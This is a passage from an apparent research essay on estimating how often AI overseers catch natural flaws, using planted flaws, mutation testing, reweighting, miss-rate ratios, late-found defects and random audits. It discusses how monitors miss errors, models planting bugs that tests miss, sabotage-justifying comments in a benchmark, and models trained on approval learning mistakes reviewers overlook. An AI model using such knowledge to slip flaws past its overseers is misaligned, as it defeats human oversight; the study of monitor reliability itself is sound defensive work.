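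Mutation testing also avoids the problem of flags on parents. Testers start with tests that pass on the original program, so any new failure must come from the change. In the notation used for overseers, *f*<sub>0</sub> is zero and paired discrimination equals the detection rate. Signs of editing also can't affect a test's result, as they might affect an overseer's, because a test checks only what the program does.

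A deeper difference concerns the coupling effect, the tendency of tests that catch simple bugs to catch complex ones too. In software, the reason for this is fairly clear. A test that checks whether `smaller(1, 2)` returns 1 will fail whenever the function returns something else, whether the cause is one wrong symbol or a flawed algorithm.

An overseer who reads the function has to notice the mistake or work out its consequences. Spotting a reversed comparison takes attention to one line, while spotting a misguided algorithm takes an understanding of the whole method, so somebody could be very good at the first and poor at the second. The evidence for coupling in tests therefore gives little reason to expect it in reviewers, except perhaps those who check work by running it. Mahmud's models, for instance, did worse on natural bugs than on planted ones.

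The evidence may not apply to other kinds of software. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) reports that researchers often substitute mutants for real faults in deep learning programs, but that nobody had systematically studied how well the mutants represent those faults. Real faults in these programs are hard to obtain, and one earlier team could reproduce only 52% of those in curated collections.

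### Ranking suites and estimating a rate

Most studies of mutation testing aim to compare test suites, which is easier than estimating how many natural bugs a suite will catch. Suppose one suite kills 80% of mutants and catches 40% of natural bugs, while another kills 60% and catches 30%. The mutation scores rank the suites correctly, even though each score is double the percentage of natural bugs caught.

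Equivalent mutants also do less harm when test suites are being compared. Just and colleagues left them in because every suite they compared was run on the same ones, and an equivalent mutant lowers all the scores equally without changing their order.

Mutation scores can even rank test suites in the wrong order. Papadakis and colleagues' results suggest that the scores are a weak guide to which of two suites of the same size will catch a particular bug. *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018) considers methods for choosing which tests to run first. It cites Patterson and colleagues, who studied four such methods and concluded that mutants may not be an effective substitute for real faults. One possible reason is that mutation tools spread mutants fairly evenly over a program, whereas real faults may cluster in a few places.

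A researcher may only want to know whether an assistant helps an overseer catch flaws. The experience with mutants gives some support to using planted flaws to compare overseers with and without the assistant, provided that the two conditions are otherwise alike. A researcher who wants to know how many natural flaws the overseer misses needs the rate itself, and mutation testing offers little evidence for that use beyond the close match for Space.

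### Whether AI errors are close to correct work

The competent programmer hypothesis was about people who understood their task. Whether it fits AI depends on the kind of error. Models do make the sort of slip it describes, such as a shifted index in otherwise sound code.

But many of their errors go deeper. *SWE-ABS* (2026) examines solutions to SWE-bench, a set of tasks in which a model repairs a reported problem in a real software project. About one in five of the solutions that had passed the original tests turned out to be wrong. Their errors fell into four groups:

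| Error | Share |
|---|---|
| Wrong logic, which works on the tested cases and fails elsewhere | 46% |
| Incomplete fix, which handles the main case but misses related ones | 29% |
| Confusion between types of data, such as text and numbers | 13% |
| Mistake at a boundary, such as an index that is off by one | 12% |

Standard mutation operators imitate the last group best. The original tests had presumably already removed many simple slips, so these shares may describe fairly well the errors left for an overseer to find after the tests pass, but they don't describe all the errors models make.

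An incomplete fix could still count as close to correct, since it may need only a few more lines. Wrong logic is harder to count as close, because the model may have misunderstood what the program had to do and correctly implemented that misunderstanding. It would then fail the condition about understanding in Budd and colleagues' assumption.

The same goes for work other than code. A proof with one invalid step may need only a small repair. If the whole strategy fails, or the claim is false, a small repair may not be enough, and changing one step of a sound proof will not produce a flaw of this kind.

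## Why overseers catch planted and natural flaws at different rates

To measure how much harder natural flaws are to catch than planted ones, a researcher needs the same overseers to check comparable work containing each kind. Few experiments do this, and the one that comes closest uses circuit designs.

### Real bugs and mutants in the same circuits

Mahmud's test of twelve models on Verilog code includes 42 designs that each come in three versions:

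- a correct reference
- a version with a real bug, left by a Qwen2.5-Coder model that had tried to write the circuit
- a mutant, which is the reference with one small change, such as a swapped operator

The reference version passes a simulation test, and the versions with the real bug and the mutant fail it. Each model saw the specification and one version at a time, and judged whether the code met the specification. Every real bug has a matching mutant in the same design, so harder circuits or vaguer specifications can't explain a difference in catch rates between real bugs and mutants.

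Twelve models and 42 designs give 504 judgments of each kind:

| | Real bugs | Mutants |
|---|---|---|
| Missed by the twelve models | 28 of 504 (5.6%) | 9 of 504 (1.8%) |
| Missed by the eleven models other than Llama 3.3 70B | 19 of 462 (4.1%) | 5 of 462 (1.1%) |
| Correct references rejected in the same set of reviews | 22% | 21% |

The models missed real bugs about three times as often as they missed mutants. They rejected the correct references at nearly the same rate in both sets of reviews, so a general change in how suspicious they were doesn't explain the gap.

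The result is less certain than it would be with 504 independent judgments. There were only 42 real bugs, so a few hard ones that many models missed could account for much of the gap. Ten of the twelve models missed more real bugs than mutants. The exceptions were GPT-4.1, which missed one of each, and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which missed one mutant and no real bugs.

The versions differ in more than the origin of the bug. A mutant is almost identical to the reference, while the version with a real bug is a separate attempt at the same circuit. The references come from a public benchmark, and Mahmud notes they may be in the models' training data. A model that remembered a reference might recognize a mutant as a slightly altered copy, but that wouldn't help it catch a real bug.

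The size of the gap also depends on the choice of mutants. In the full set of 50, the models missed 5% of the mutants that swap the two outcomes of a conditional, close to the 5.6% for real bugs. They missed only 0.8% of the other mutants. A researcher who had planted only swapped outcomes might have found almost no gap.

### Six bugs that were not bugs

Natural flaws need checking as much as planted ones. Mahmud's collection began with 120 designs, each with a version that failed its simulation test. Mahmud examined the versions that failed narrowly and found that six had no logical error. Three contained an explicit delay, so their correct outputs arrived too late for the test's clock. The other three differed from the reference only in the first moments of the simulation.

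The models accepted these versions in 59 of 72 reviews. The scoring counted each acceptance as a missed bug, and these acceptances made up half of all misses on the 120 designs. Removing the six designs lowered the miss rate from 8.2% to 4.3%. It also removed a false pattern in which most models seemed to miss 30% to 50% of the bugs from one specially trained code generator. Mahmud traced those misses to the three circuits with delays.

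Most of the real bugs and all of the mutants came from a collection that Zhu and Ranawat (2026) examine in *What Do RTL Repair Benchmarks Actually Measure?* They compared simulation with formal checks of whether two circuits are equivalent. Nearly all of the false differences came from how a circuit resets or behaves in its first clock cycle.

Invalid flaws in the natural set make natural flaws look harder to catch than they are. If every model disagrees with the answer key, the key may be wrong. In one design, all twelve models accepted one of the six versions, though the key marked it as flawed. In another, all twelve rejected the reference, which turned out not to match its own specification.

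### A much larger gap in code review

In *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026) report a far larger gap. They gave five models 100 short code changes with bugs planted by fixed rules, and 50 bug-fix pull requests from eight well-known open-source projects. The best model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had an F1 score of 0.847 on the planted bugs and 0.066 on the real ones.

Realism may not account for the whole drop, because the real changes were also much longer, with a median of 117 lines compared with 5 for the planted ones. Kumar and colleagues also sorted the results by length, and F1 was at least 0.65 for changes of up to 50 lines and at most 0.07 for longer ones. But no planted change was longer than 40 lines, and their counts imply that only two of the real ones were 50 lines or shorter. Sorting by length therefore gives almost the same two groups as sorting by origin, so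 it can't show whether length or origin explains the drop.

The answer key for the real bugs is also doubtful. A program made it by treating each block of code that a fix removed or changed as the location of a bug. But fixing one bug may require changes to several blocks, and a fix may also tidy up unrelated code. The real pull requests had almost five labeled bugs each, while each planted sample had one. Claude Haiku 4.5 made about two comments per real pull request, so it would have missed most of the labels even if every comment had been right. The paper also doesn't mention reversing the fixes to put the bugs back. If the researchers didn't do this, the models were reviewing changes that had fixed the bugs they were supposed to find.

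The same model scored 0.364 on the Martian Code Review Benchmark, which has 50 other real pull requests and a list of problems that people selected. That is still far below 0.847, but more than five times 0.066. The projects and scoring also differed, so this comparison is imperfect too, but it suggests that much of the original drop came from how Kumar and colleagues built their real set.

One of the study's three authors works for VibeOps, which has a commercial interest in the subject because it makes an automated code-review platform. Every model used VibeOps's review instructions, so the results cover only one vendor's setup.

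### Small, local changes

One likely reason for the gap in Mahmud's circuits is that a mutant's error is in a single visible symbol, so an overseer can notice it without understanding the whole circuit.

Small changes can still be hard to catch. Mahmud's wider collection includes some bugs that engineers planted by hand. One is in a circuit that should store the last nine bits of its input, moving each bit along one place when a new one arrives. The altered version copies eight of the bits back to their own places, so they never move. Claude Haiku 5.5 accepted the circuit and described it as holding the last nine inputs.

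In Kumar and colleagues' study, the planting rules included two kinds of performance bug, such as a database query that the program repeats for every item in a list. Four of the five models caught no performance bugs. The faulty code may take up only a line or two, but whether it does harm depends on how much data the program handles, which the change itself doesn't show.

### Signs of editing

Inserting an error can disrupt the text around it, and an overseer may react to the disruption. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) had a model plant 1,164 contradictions in copies of 257 papers on AI. People who read 50 of the contradictions thought 34% didn't fit with the neighboring sentences and 8% were obviously written by AI. Teo and colleagues point out that a contradiction can interrupt a passage even when a person writes it. This makes it hard to tell whether an overseer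 is reacting to signs of editing or to the flaw itself.

Their best reviewing system found more than 70% of the contradictions in papers' main claims. It found only 16% to 26% of the errors that had led authors to withdraw real papers, depending on how closely the review had to match the author's explanation. Signs of editing may have contributed to this difference, but there are other explanations:

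- The withdrawn papers were mostly in mathematics and physics, while the system was designed for machine-learning papers.
- The system cut the main text off at ten pages, so it may never have seen an error late in a long proof.
- Some authors gave only a vague reason for withdrawing. One mentioned a flaw in Lemma 9 and nothing more. The system's review had questioned Lemma 9, but the stricter scoring rule gave it no credit.

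Planted bugs in code can show signs that they were planted, too. Pushkar and colleagues warn that their inserted vulnerabilities may bring sudden style changes, which models could learn to recognize. The comments that justified sabotage in *BuggyMLE* are another sign.

If researchers throw out edits that read badly, the remaining flaws may be unusual in another way. Fox and colleagues tried 126 times to remove every mention of a fact from a clinical note. A panel of models rejected 44% of the attempts, mostly because the fact was still there or the note no longer read naturally. About half of the critical details that a note-taker could plausibly get wrong appeared in more than one place in the notes. A test of only complete omissions would therefore overrepresent facts that are easy to remove.

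Another option is to let the bug arise by accident. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) compares several ways of making bugs. People found bugs that a model made while rewriting working code more realistic than bugs a model was told to insert. They preferred bugs from a model that had learned from real fixes run in reverse.

Signs of editing don't always matter, as the harmless edits to Ghafouri's medical records showed.

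### Familiar kinds of error

A person or model asked for a bug is likely to think of a standard one. Keramati, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models*, asked models to imitate the logical errors of students in an introductory programming course. Two of the researchers then read 401 programs without knowing which were written by students and which by Claude Sonnet 4.

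They took 164 of the 196 generated programs (84%) for students' work. They also rated the generated errors as more plausible than the real ones, by 4.27 to 3.78 on a five-point scale. The paper doesn't say how often they recognized real students' work as human, so the 84% may partly reflect a tendency to answer "human". Even so, the generated errors were clearly convincing one at a time. As a group, they covered a narrower range:

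| Type of error | Students | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty condition in an `if` statement or loop | 24.9% | 46.4% |
| Mistake at a boundary, such as an index off by one | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| Wrong use of a variable's scope | 5.4% | 0% |
| No single named type | 28.3% | 7.1% |

The last row includes programs with the wrong overall strategy and programs with several slips. The planted flaws are narrow partly because the instructions were to put exactly one logical error in each program.

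This difference in error types is enough to create a gap in catch rates. Suppose an overseer catches 90% of faulty conditions and boundary mistakes and 50% of all other errors, regardless of who made them. It would catch 77% of the generated errors and 65% of the students' errors. Checking whether each planted error looks realistic would not reveal this gap.

Bugs that models make by accident may cover more types than planted ones. Sonwane and colleagues found that the bugs their agents introduced while adding features were spread fairly evenly across types, while those in an earlier synthetic collection were concentrated in a few.

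Researchers studying text summaries met the same problem before language models were widely used as overseers. In *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, Goyal and Durrett (2021) trained programs on synthetic errors to detect false statements in summaries. These detectors were right more than 90% of the time on new synthetic errors and about 75% of the time on real errors in summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles. On XSum, a set of one-sentence news summaries that reword their sources heavily, they scored 51% to 54%, barely better than guessing. So how well the same planted errors represent natural ones can vary widely with the kind of writing.

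### Errors that survive the producer's checks

Before an overseer sees its work, a model may reread it, run tests and fix the flaws it finds. The natural flaws that remain have got past those checks, whereas a planted flaw usually hasn't been through any of them.

Suppose a model makes 80 easy mistakes and 20 hard ones, and its own checks remove 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. That leaves 8 easy mistakes and 18 hard ones. An overseer that catches 90% of easy mistakes and 30% of hard ones would have caught 78% of the original 100, but it catches only 48% of the remaining 26. If a researcher plants flaws in the original proportions, the measured detection rate will be 30 points too high.

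Training can have a similar effect. If people reward a model for answers that look right, the model learns to avoid the mistakes they notice but not the ones they overlook. An overseer that relies on the same cues as those people will tend to overlook those mistakes too.

One of Mahmud's real bugs shows how an error can look right. The specification required everything in the circuit to happen on the rising edge of the clock signal, but the model's code reset the circuit as soon as the reset signal arrived. Many circuits do this on purpose, so the line looks wrong only when compared with the specification. Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted the code. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 rejected it, but objected to a different line, which was legal, and never mentioned the reset.

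Mahmud suggests that real bugs are harder to catch because they sit in code that a model generated to look right. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it. A test would need to compare natural flaws from before and after the producer's checks, or from models with and without training to produce code that looks right.

### Blind spots shared by producer and overseer

An overseer that resembles the producer may repeat the producer's mistakes when it checks the work. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) provide some of the best evidence for this in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*. They trained three small models to multiply four-digit numbers and solve four-by-four sudoku puzzles step by step. They planted errors in a fifth of the training examples and followed each error with a statement that it was wrong and the correct step, hoping the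 models would learn to notice and correct their own errors.

The planted errors in multiplication were very close to natural ones. When 10,000 planted errors were generated for each step that a model had got wrong by itself, the exact natural error appeared among them in 95% to 99% of cases, depending on the model.

The researchers then gave the trained models unfinished solutions that ended in an error, either a planted one or one made by a copy of the same model that had never seen planted errors:

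| Model and task | Planted errors recognized | Natural errors recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

Qwen2.5 had the smallest drop in multiplication, where it corrected 99% of the planted errors but only 40% of the natural ones. In a quarter of its failures to correct a natural error, it repeated the same wrong step. The training raised multiplication accuracy by less than 5 percentage points. It raised sudoku accuracy by about 10 points for two of the models and not at all for the third.

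The planted errors closely match the natural ones but are much easier to recognize, probably because they occur at different steps. For example, a planting program might add a false carry to the step 9,872 + 86,380 = 96,252 and write 106,252. The program picks the step at random, so it will usually pick one that the model can do, and the model will detect the wrong answer. Natural errors occur at steps the model can't do reliably, so if the model repeats the calculation, it may well get the same wrong answer.

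A researcher can therefore match the type, size and frequency of natural errors and still get the wrong detection rate. The planted errors would also have to fall where the overseer is likely to go wrong. But these were very small models on simple tasks, and each checked the errors of a near copy of itself. A different overseer might not share the producer's weak points.

Other experiments suggest that shared blind spots are only part of the explanation. Most of the real bugs in Mahmud's experiment came from Qwen models, and none of the twelve overseers was a Qwen model, though models trained on similar code may still share weaknesses. Bologna and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to plant errors in radiology reports and found no sign that GPT-4.1 was unusually good or bad at detecting them.

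An overseer can also miss errors that it rarely makes, as GPT-5.5 did with errors of structure in Kong and colleagues' test.

### Flaws that are spread out or interact

Some flaws can't be found by checking each step separately. Kong and colleagues found that most of the invalid proofs that checkers accepted had errors of reasoning or structure, and concluded that current checkers struggle to examine an argument as a whole. A planted flaw that changes one step won't test this ability unless the step seems valid until the reader compares it with the rest of the proof.

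Planted flaws can involve more than one module. One bug in Wu and colleagues' machine-learning projects changed a small constant that a program adds to smooth its calculations. Another module used the same constant, so the change also shifted a threshold there. Each module would look reasonable to somebody who read it alone.

Natural flaws also tend to come in groups. Fox and colleagues found an average of 10.7 material discrepancies per note in one collection of clinicians' notes and 7.1 in another, while each of their altered notes had a single planted flaw. When a note has many flaws, an overseer may stop after finding a few, or treat several as one problem. When Bologna and colleagues tested overseers on radiology reports in which experts had marked the errors, most reported too many errors if there were fewer than six and too few if there were more.

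But a note with many flaws also gives an overseer many chances to object. If the overseer has an independent 20% chance of noticing each of seven flaws, it will notice at least one 79% of the time. Natural flaws would then look much easier to catch if the researcher counted flagged notes rather than individual flaws.

### When natural flaws are easier to catch

Natural flaws can be easier to catch than planted ones if the natural set contains only flaws that somebody has already found. This probably explains why human reviewers did better on the natural bugs than on the planted ones in the CriticGPT experiments.

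A similar selection affects a set of mathematics papers in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, where the natural errors are ones that the papers' authors later corrected. As *Pseudo-Formalization* points out, those authors may not know about other errors, or may have fixed some without saying so. Each corrected error was hard enough for the author to miss before the paper appeared but easy enough for somebody to find afterwards, so it isn't obvious whether these errors are easier or harder to catch than a typical error in a new proof.

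Fox and colleagues' results on commercial products also show a higher catch rate for natural flaws, even after subtracting the rate of flags on notes without a known flaw. With that subtraction, their two improved methods score 30 and 41 percentage points on the commercial notes with confirmed omissions, and 22 and 31 on the notes with planted ones. The extra flaws in real notes may explain some of this difference. The way the researchers confirmed omissions may also contribute. A panel of models had to agree that a fact was missing, so any omission that models tend to overlook would not have been counted.

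## Estimating natural detection from planted detection

Researchers can try to correct for the differences between planted and natural flaws, but every correction requires some information about natural flaws, which they lack when nobody can grade the work.

### Reweighting by type

The simplest correction keeps the detection rate for each type of flaw and weights it by how common that type is among natural flaws. Suppose an overseer catches 90% of local errors, such as a wrong symbol, and 40% of omissions. If 80% of the planted flaws are local errors and 20% are omissions, it catches 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40%, or 80%, of them. If 30% of natural flaws are local errors and 70% are omissions, it catches 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 40%, or 55%, of those. Out of 100 natural flaws it misses 45, and 42 of those are omissions.

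An overseer with a high average catch rate can therefore still miss one type of flaw. The benchmark grader in Ghafouri's study caught 91% of the planted flaws but none of the skipped laboratory checks, and it missed the same kind of flaw in real agent runs.

Reweighting assumes that an overseer catches planted and natural flaws of the same type equally often. This can be badly wrong. Mohammadi's overseer caught 44 of 50 planted early stops but only 6 of 13 natural ones.

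It also requires the natural mix. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, provide real numbers to try it on. They built an error checker from GPT-5 and planted 90 errors in copies of five papers they had co-authored, of which the checker caught 60.0%. They also ran it on 2,500 published AI papers and sorted the mistakes it reported:

| Type of mistake | Planted ones caught | Share of mistakes reported in published papers |
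|---|---|---|
| Mathematics or formula | 66.7% | 54.0% |
| Text | 55.9% | 31.4% |
| Table or figure | 61.9% | 9.3% |
| Cross-reference | 53.8% | 5.3% |

Weighting the middle column by the last one gives a natural detection rate of 62.2%. But the last column covers only mistakes the checker reported, so it overstates how common the types it is good at finding are. Litvak suggests correcting for this by dividing the number of mistakes found of each type by that type's detection rate. If an overseer catches 10% of the mistakes of one type, there should be ten times as many as it found. This is Mills's estimate applied to each type separately, and it lowers the result to 61.7%.

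The corrections are small because the checker did about equally well on all four types. That isn't very reassuring, since the types are broad. "Mathematics" includes both a typo in an equation and an invalid proof, and the mix of those two could differ a lot between the planted and the natural errors. Also, people who reviewed 316 of the checker's reports judged about a sixth of them to be false alarms.

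Litvak points out that dividing by the detection rate fails when no system catches a type of flaw, as happened with seven of the planted omissions. The number found and the detection rate are then both zero, so the estimate is undefined. Low detection rates make the estimate imprecise. If an overseer catches 1 of 10 planted flaws of some type, the Wilson interval for its detection rate is 1.8% to 40%, so the multiplier applied to the number of natural flaws it finds could be anything from 2.5 to 56.

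Having people measure the natural mix doesn't settle it either. Fox and colleagues cite three audits of AI-written clinical notes, in which omissions made up between 54% and 86% of all errors. Their overseer that checked both accuracy and completeness scored 0.79 on added or changed content and 0.54 on omissions, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Its average would be 0.66 if omissions were 54% of errors and 0.57 if they were 86%. In *One note in three* (2026), a companion study of commercial products, changing only the standard of review raised the share of notes with a reported error from 28% to 97%.

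Reweighting cannot work when the planted and natural flaws share no categories. In *DataTrace*, Kwok, Lin and Luo (2026) planted faults in data pipelines, the chains of programs that turn raw records into reports. They also collected real incidents, in which a user's query ran without error but answered the wrong question. By their measure, the planted and real faults had no category in common.

### Carrying over a ratio

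Another approach is to measure, where ground truth exists, how much more often an overseer misses natural flaws than planted ones, and then apply that ratio where ground truth doesn't exist. In Mahmud's circuits, the ratio was about three. Suppose an overseer checks a batch of proofs that nobody can grade. It misses 4% of the flaws planted in them and finds 88 natural flaws. The estimate depends heavily on the ratio:

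| Assumed ratio | Natural flaws missed | Natural flaws caught | Natural flaws remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 96% | About 4 |
| 3 | 12% | 88% | 12 |
| 10 | 40% | 60% | About 59 |

We have little reason to expect a ratio from circuits to hold for proofs, and ratios vary widely even on simpler tasks. Wu, Kapur and colleagues trained small models to correct errors, and the ratio was about 5 for one model on multiplication and about 15 for another on sudoku.

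The ratio can also differ between overseers on the same task. Kwok and colleagues asked models to find the part of a pipeline that was causing a problem. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 31% of the planted faults but only 1 of 39 real ones. DeepSeek V4 Flash failed on 59% of the planted faults and 38 of 40 real ones. A researcher who measured the ratio on one of these models and applied it to the other would badly misestimate the second model's natural detection rate.

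Multiplying miss rates doesn't work well for very good or very bad overseers. Six of Mahmud's twelve models missed no mutants in the matched circuits, so any ratio gives them a predicted miss rate of zero on real bugs, but together they missed 11 of 252. If an overseer misses 40% of planted flaws, a ratio of three gives a predicted miss rate of 120% on natural ones.

To avoid impossible results, a researcher can multiply the odds of a miss, which are the share missed divided by the share caught. In Mahmud's circuits, the odds were about 3.2 times as high for real bugs as for mutants. At that ratio, a planted miss rate of 40% implies a natural miss rate of 68%, and a planted miss rate of 4% implies 12%, the same as the simple ratio gives. The circuit results don't show which calculation is right for an overseer that misses many flaws, because nearly all of the models missed few. It therefore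 seems best to report a range of ratios, as in the table, with the evidence for each.

### Flaws that somebody found late

Some natural flaws pass review and surface later. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose that AI companies track these. For a random sample of code changes, data analyses and other work produced by AI, a company would record what kind of review each received, which defects were found, how serious they were, and whether they were found during review, before the work went into use, or afterwards. The flaws are realistic because they occur in AI work that people rely on. But Chan and colleagues expect this tracking to take more effort than any of their other measures of oversight that companies could start tracking.

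If review finds 80 defects in a batch of work and 20 more surface later, the detection rate appears to be 80%. This counts only the missed flaws that surfaced. If just a quarter of missed flaws ever do, the review missed 80, and its detection rate was 50%. If a tenth do, it missed 200, and the rate was 29%. In general, if review finds *D* defects, *L* surface later, and a share *u* of the missed ones ever surface, the detection rate is

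*D* / (*D* + *L*/*u*)

Nobody knows *u*, and it's unlikely to be the same for all flaws. A bug that crashes a program will be noticed quickly, while a slightly wrong number in an analysis may never be noticed. Chance also affects which flaws are found. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a bug in TrueNAS, an open-source storage system, that silently wiped a store of encryption keys every time the system synchronized. The automated reviewer found it only because somebody was changing code nearby. Before that, a count of known defects would have omitted it.

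*u* also depends on time, since recent work has had less chance to reveal its flaws. A team might see fewer late defects this quarter only because the quarter isn't over. Chan and colleagues warn that existing checks may catch human errors better than AI errors, in which case AI work could appear to have fewer late defects than it does.

Researchers can also reuse a flaw that was found late by putting it back into the work and showing it to a new overseer who doesn't know about the fix. These flaws are natural and, unlike most planted flaws, have already got past at least one reviewer. But they don't include easy flaws, which the original review caught, or flaws too obscure for anyone to have found since. The detection rate on them could therefore be higher or lower than the rate on all natural flaws. Researchers who need more examples could train a model on reversed fixes to produce new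 bugs, as *SWE-at-Scale* does, but these will probably resemble the bugs that people happened to find and fix.

A random audit is a better way to deal with flaws that never surface. *TensorBound* (2026), a study of bugs in the software that runs AI models, used one to test its initial filter for bug reports. Two people independently checked 600 of the reports the filter had excluded and found four that it should have kept. At that rate, the filter wrongly excluded about 45 reports in total, compared with 264 that the study kept. The filter's detection rate was therefore about 85%, with an interval of 70% to 95%.

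The same method could work for an overseer if experts carefully rechecked a random sample of the work it had approved. The sample would have to be fairly large, because even 600 checks left a wide interval. The method would measure only flaws the experts could recognize, so it is least useful for work beyond any expert's ability.

### Bounds on the natural rate

If no correction is trustworthy, a researcher might settle for a lower bound on the natural detection rate. One way to get it is to search for the flaws that the overseer finds hardest to catch, for example by training models to plant them, as Leike proposed. If the overseer still catches 60% of those, it should catch at least 60% of natural flaws, provided that the search hasn't missed harder types that occur naturally. A very thorough search may push the detection rate close to zero, which makes the bound safe but useless. Somebody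 also has to confirm that the planted flaws are real, since the search can produce harmless edits, which are the hardest of all to catch.

The ordinary planted rate may be higher than the natural rate, but it isn't a safe upper bound. Planted flaws are often small and local, and they haven't been through the producer's own checks, so an overseer may miss a larger share of natural flaws. Several comparisons fit this. Mahmud's models missed more real bugs than mutants. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022) found that fuzzers could catch the bugs planted by LAVA with fairly simple techniques, but the study couldn't reproduce earlier discoveries of natural bugs, even with similar resources.

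The bound doesn't always hold. If the two mixes in the first example were swapped, so that the planted flaws were mostly omissions and the natural ones mostly local errors, the overseer would catch 55% of planted flaws and 80% of natural ones. A difficulty filter like the one in *FLAWS* can also break the bound, because it removes the easy planted flaws but not the easy natural ones.

*DataTrace* provides a counterexample. GPT-5.6 Sol located 97% of the real faults but only 69% of the planted ones. The planted set included some very hard types, such as renamed columns, for which the model gave a correct answer backed by enough evidence only 8% of the time. The real incidents came with a description of what the user had wanted, which may have helped a capable model. The agents knew that something was wrong in both cases, so the experiment measured how well they located faults, not whether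 they would have noticed them unprompted.

A researcher who wants to use the planted rate as an upper bound therefore has to argue for it in each case. The argument is fairly strong if the planted flaws are simple and unfiltered, and if no type of flaw that the overseer finds hard to catch is more common among them than among natural flaws.

### Ranking overseers

A weaker claim is that planted flaws rank overseers in the right order. In *DataTrace*, planted and real flaws both ranked GPT-5.6 Sol first, DeepSeek V4 Flash second and Gemini 3.5 Flash third, even though success rates on the two were very different. An earlier comparison of three older OpenAI models also found the same order for both. But a random order of three models would match one time in six, and these models were easy to rank because they were far apart in ability.

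Mahmud's results are less encouraging. Across the twelve models, the number of mutants missed had a rank correlation of only about 0.2 with the number of real bugs missed. Llama 3.3 70B missed the most of both, but most of the others missed too few of either kind to be ranked reliably. Overall accuracy ranks the models much more consistently across the two tests, but mostly because it also counts rejections of the correct references, which were the same in both.

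The order can also depend on the mix of flaws. Fox and colleagues tested an overseer already in use, which mainly checks notes for accuracy, and another that writes a checklist for each consultation and answers it item by item. The table shows how often each one scored an altered note below its parent, with ties counting as half:

| Overseer | Added or changed content | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy check | 0.886 | 0.518 |
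| Checklist | 0.744 | 0.647 |

The accuracy check is better when omissions make up less than about 52% of the flaws, and the checklist is better when they make up more. In all the audits that Fox and colleagues cite, omissions exceeded that share of natural flaws, so a researcher who planted only added or changed content would have wrongly picked the accuracy check.

A sample of real flaws can still be unrepresentative. *Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis* discusses a benchmark that puts real vulnerabilities back into programs. If most of the known vulnerabilities are in the code that reads input files, the benchmark will favor fuzzers that test that code well over fuzzers that reach deeper into the program.

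A ranking of overseers is safer when one does better on every type of flaw, because then no change in the mix of flaws can reverse it. For example, Fox and colleagues' best simple design, which averaged eight scores, got 0.939 on added or changed content and 0.634 on omissions. A single yes-or-no verdict with the same criteria got 0.792 and 0.539, so the averaged scores would rank higher with any mix of these two types. The ranking could still be wrong if natural omissions differ from planted ones in a way that favors one design, or if a third type of flaw matters more than either.

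### Flaws that nobody can conceive

The most serious objection to all of these estimates is that people can't plant kinds of flaws they can't conceive of. Models may make such mistakes as they take on work that people don't understand. Reweighting can't include a type of flaw that isn't on the list, and a ratio measured on work people can grade covers only mistakes they could recognize.

For example, in 1821 Augustin-Louis Cauchy published a proof that the sum of a convergent series of continuous functions is continuous. Niels Henrik Abel pointed out in 1826 that some series are exceptions, but mathematicians did not explain the gap in the proof until the late 1840s. On the usual reading, it is the same kind of error as the swapped quantifiers in the proof about *f*. A researcher can easily plant this error today, but in 1821 nobody would have thought to put it on a list of errors.

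One reply is that models can plant the flaws, and they can already make ones that existing checks miss. *BugGen* (2025) used language models to plant about 1,000 bugs in five hardware designs from the OpenTitan project, and the project's own tests missed 104 of them. On another set of designs, it produced 36 bugs that the tests missed, while an existing tool produced 2. A stronger model could presumably also plant flaws that people would overlook, including types that no person would have suggested.

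This partly answers the objection. A person can understand a flaw when a model points it out, even if they had never thought of it themselves. Such flaws can be planted in a test like any others, and they extend the list of types.

But being unable to recognize a flaw is different from overlooking it. Somebody has to confirm that a planted flaw is real, which people can't do if they don't understand the explanation. Some of the 104 changes that OpenTitan's tests missed may be equivalent mutants, since a harmless change would also pass the tests. A proof checker or an experiment could sometimes confirm the harm without anyone understanding the cause, much as Abel's exceptions showed that something was wrong with Cauchy's theorem. For a research plan or a long argument in ordinary language, there may be no such check.

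The reply also doesn't show that the flaws the model plants cover the ones that matter. The model may share blind spots with the one that produced the work, so it could plant thousands of flaws without including the type that both overlook.

One can at least calculate how much the flaws that can't be planted could change the result. Suppose the estimated detection rate is 80% for the types that can be planted, and 10% of natural flaws are of other types. The overseer might catch none of those or all of them, so its overall rate is between 72% and 82%. If the other types make up half of all natural flaws, the range is 40% to 90%.

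A random audit gives limited evidence about that share. If experts recheck approved work and find 60 natural flaws, all of types already on the list, the rule of three suggests that other types make up less than about 5% of the missed flaws that the experts can recognize. The audit gives no evidence about flaws that the experts can't recognize.

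## How the test changes the overseer

A detection rate measures how well an overseer performs under test conditions. In ordinary work, the same overseer may see fewer flaws, have more at stake and not suspect that anyone is checking it. Any of these differences could change the share of flaws it catches, even if the planted flaws closely match natural ones.

### When targets are rare

Most tests contain far more flaws than ordinary work does. When flaws are rare, a larger share of an overseer's flags are false alarms, and people often miss a larger share of the flaws.

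The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed this in 2005 with simulated airport baggage screening. People judged whether each display contained a tool among overlapping images of other objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays had one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. A researcher who tested them only with tools in half of the displays would have expected them to find 93% of the rare tools, but they found 70%.

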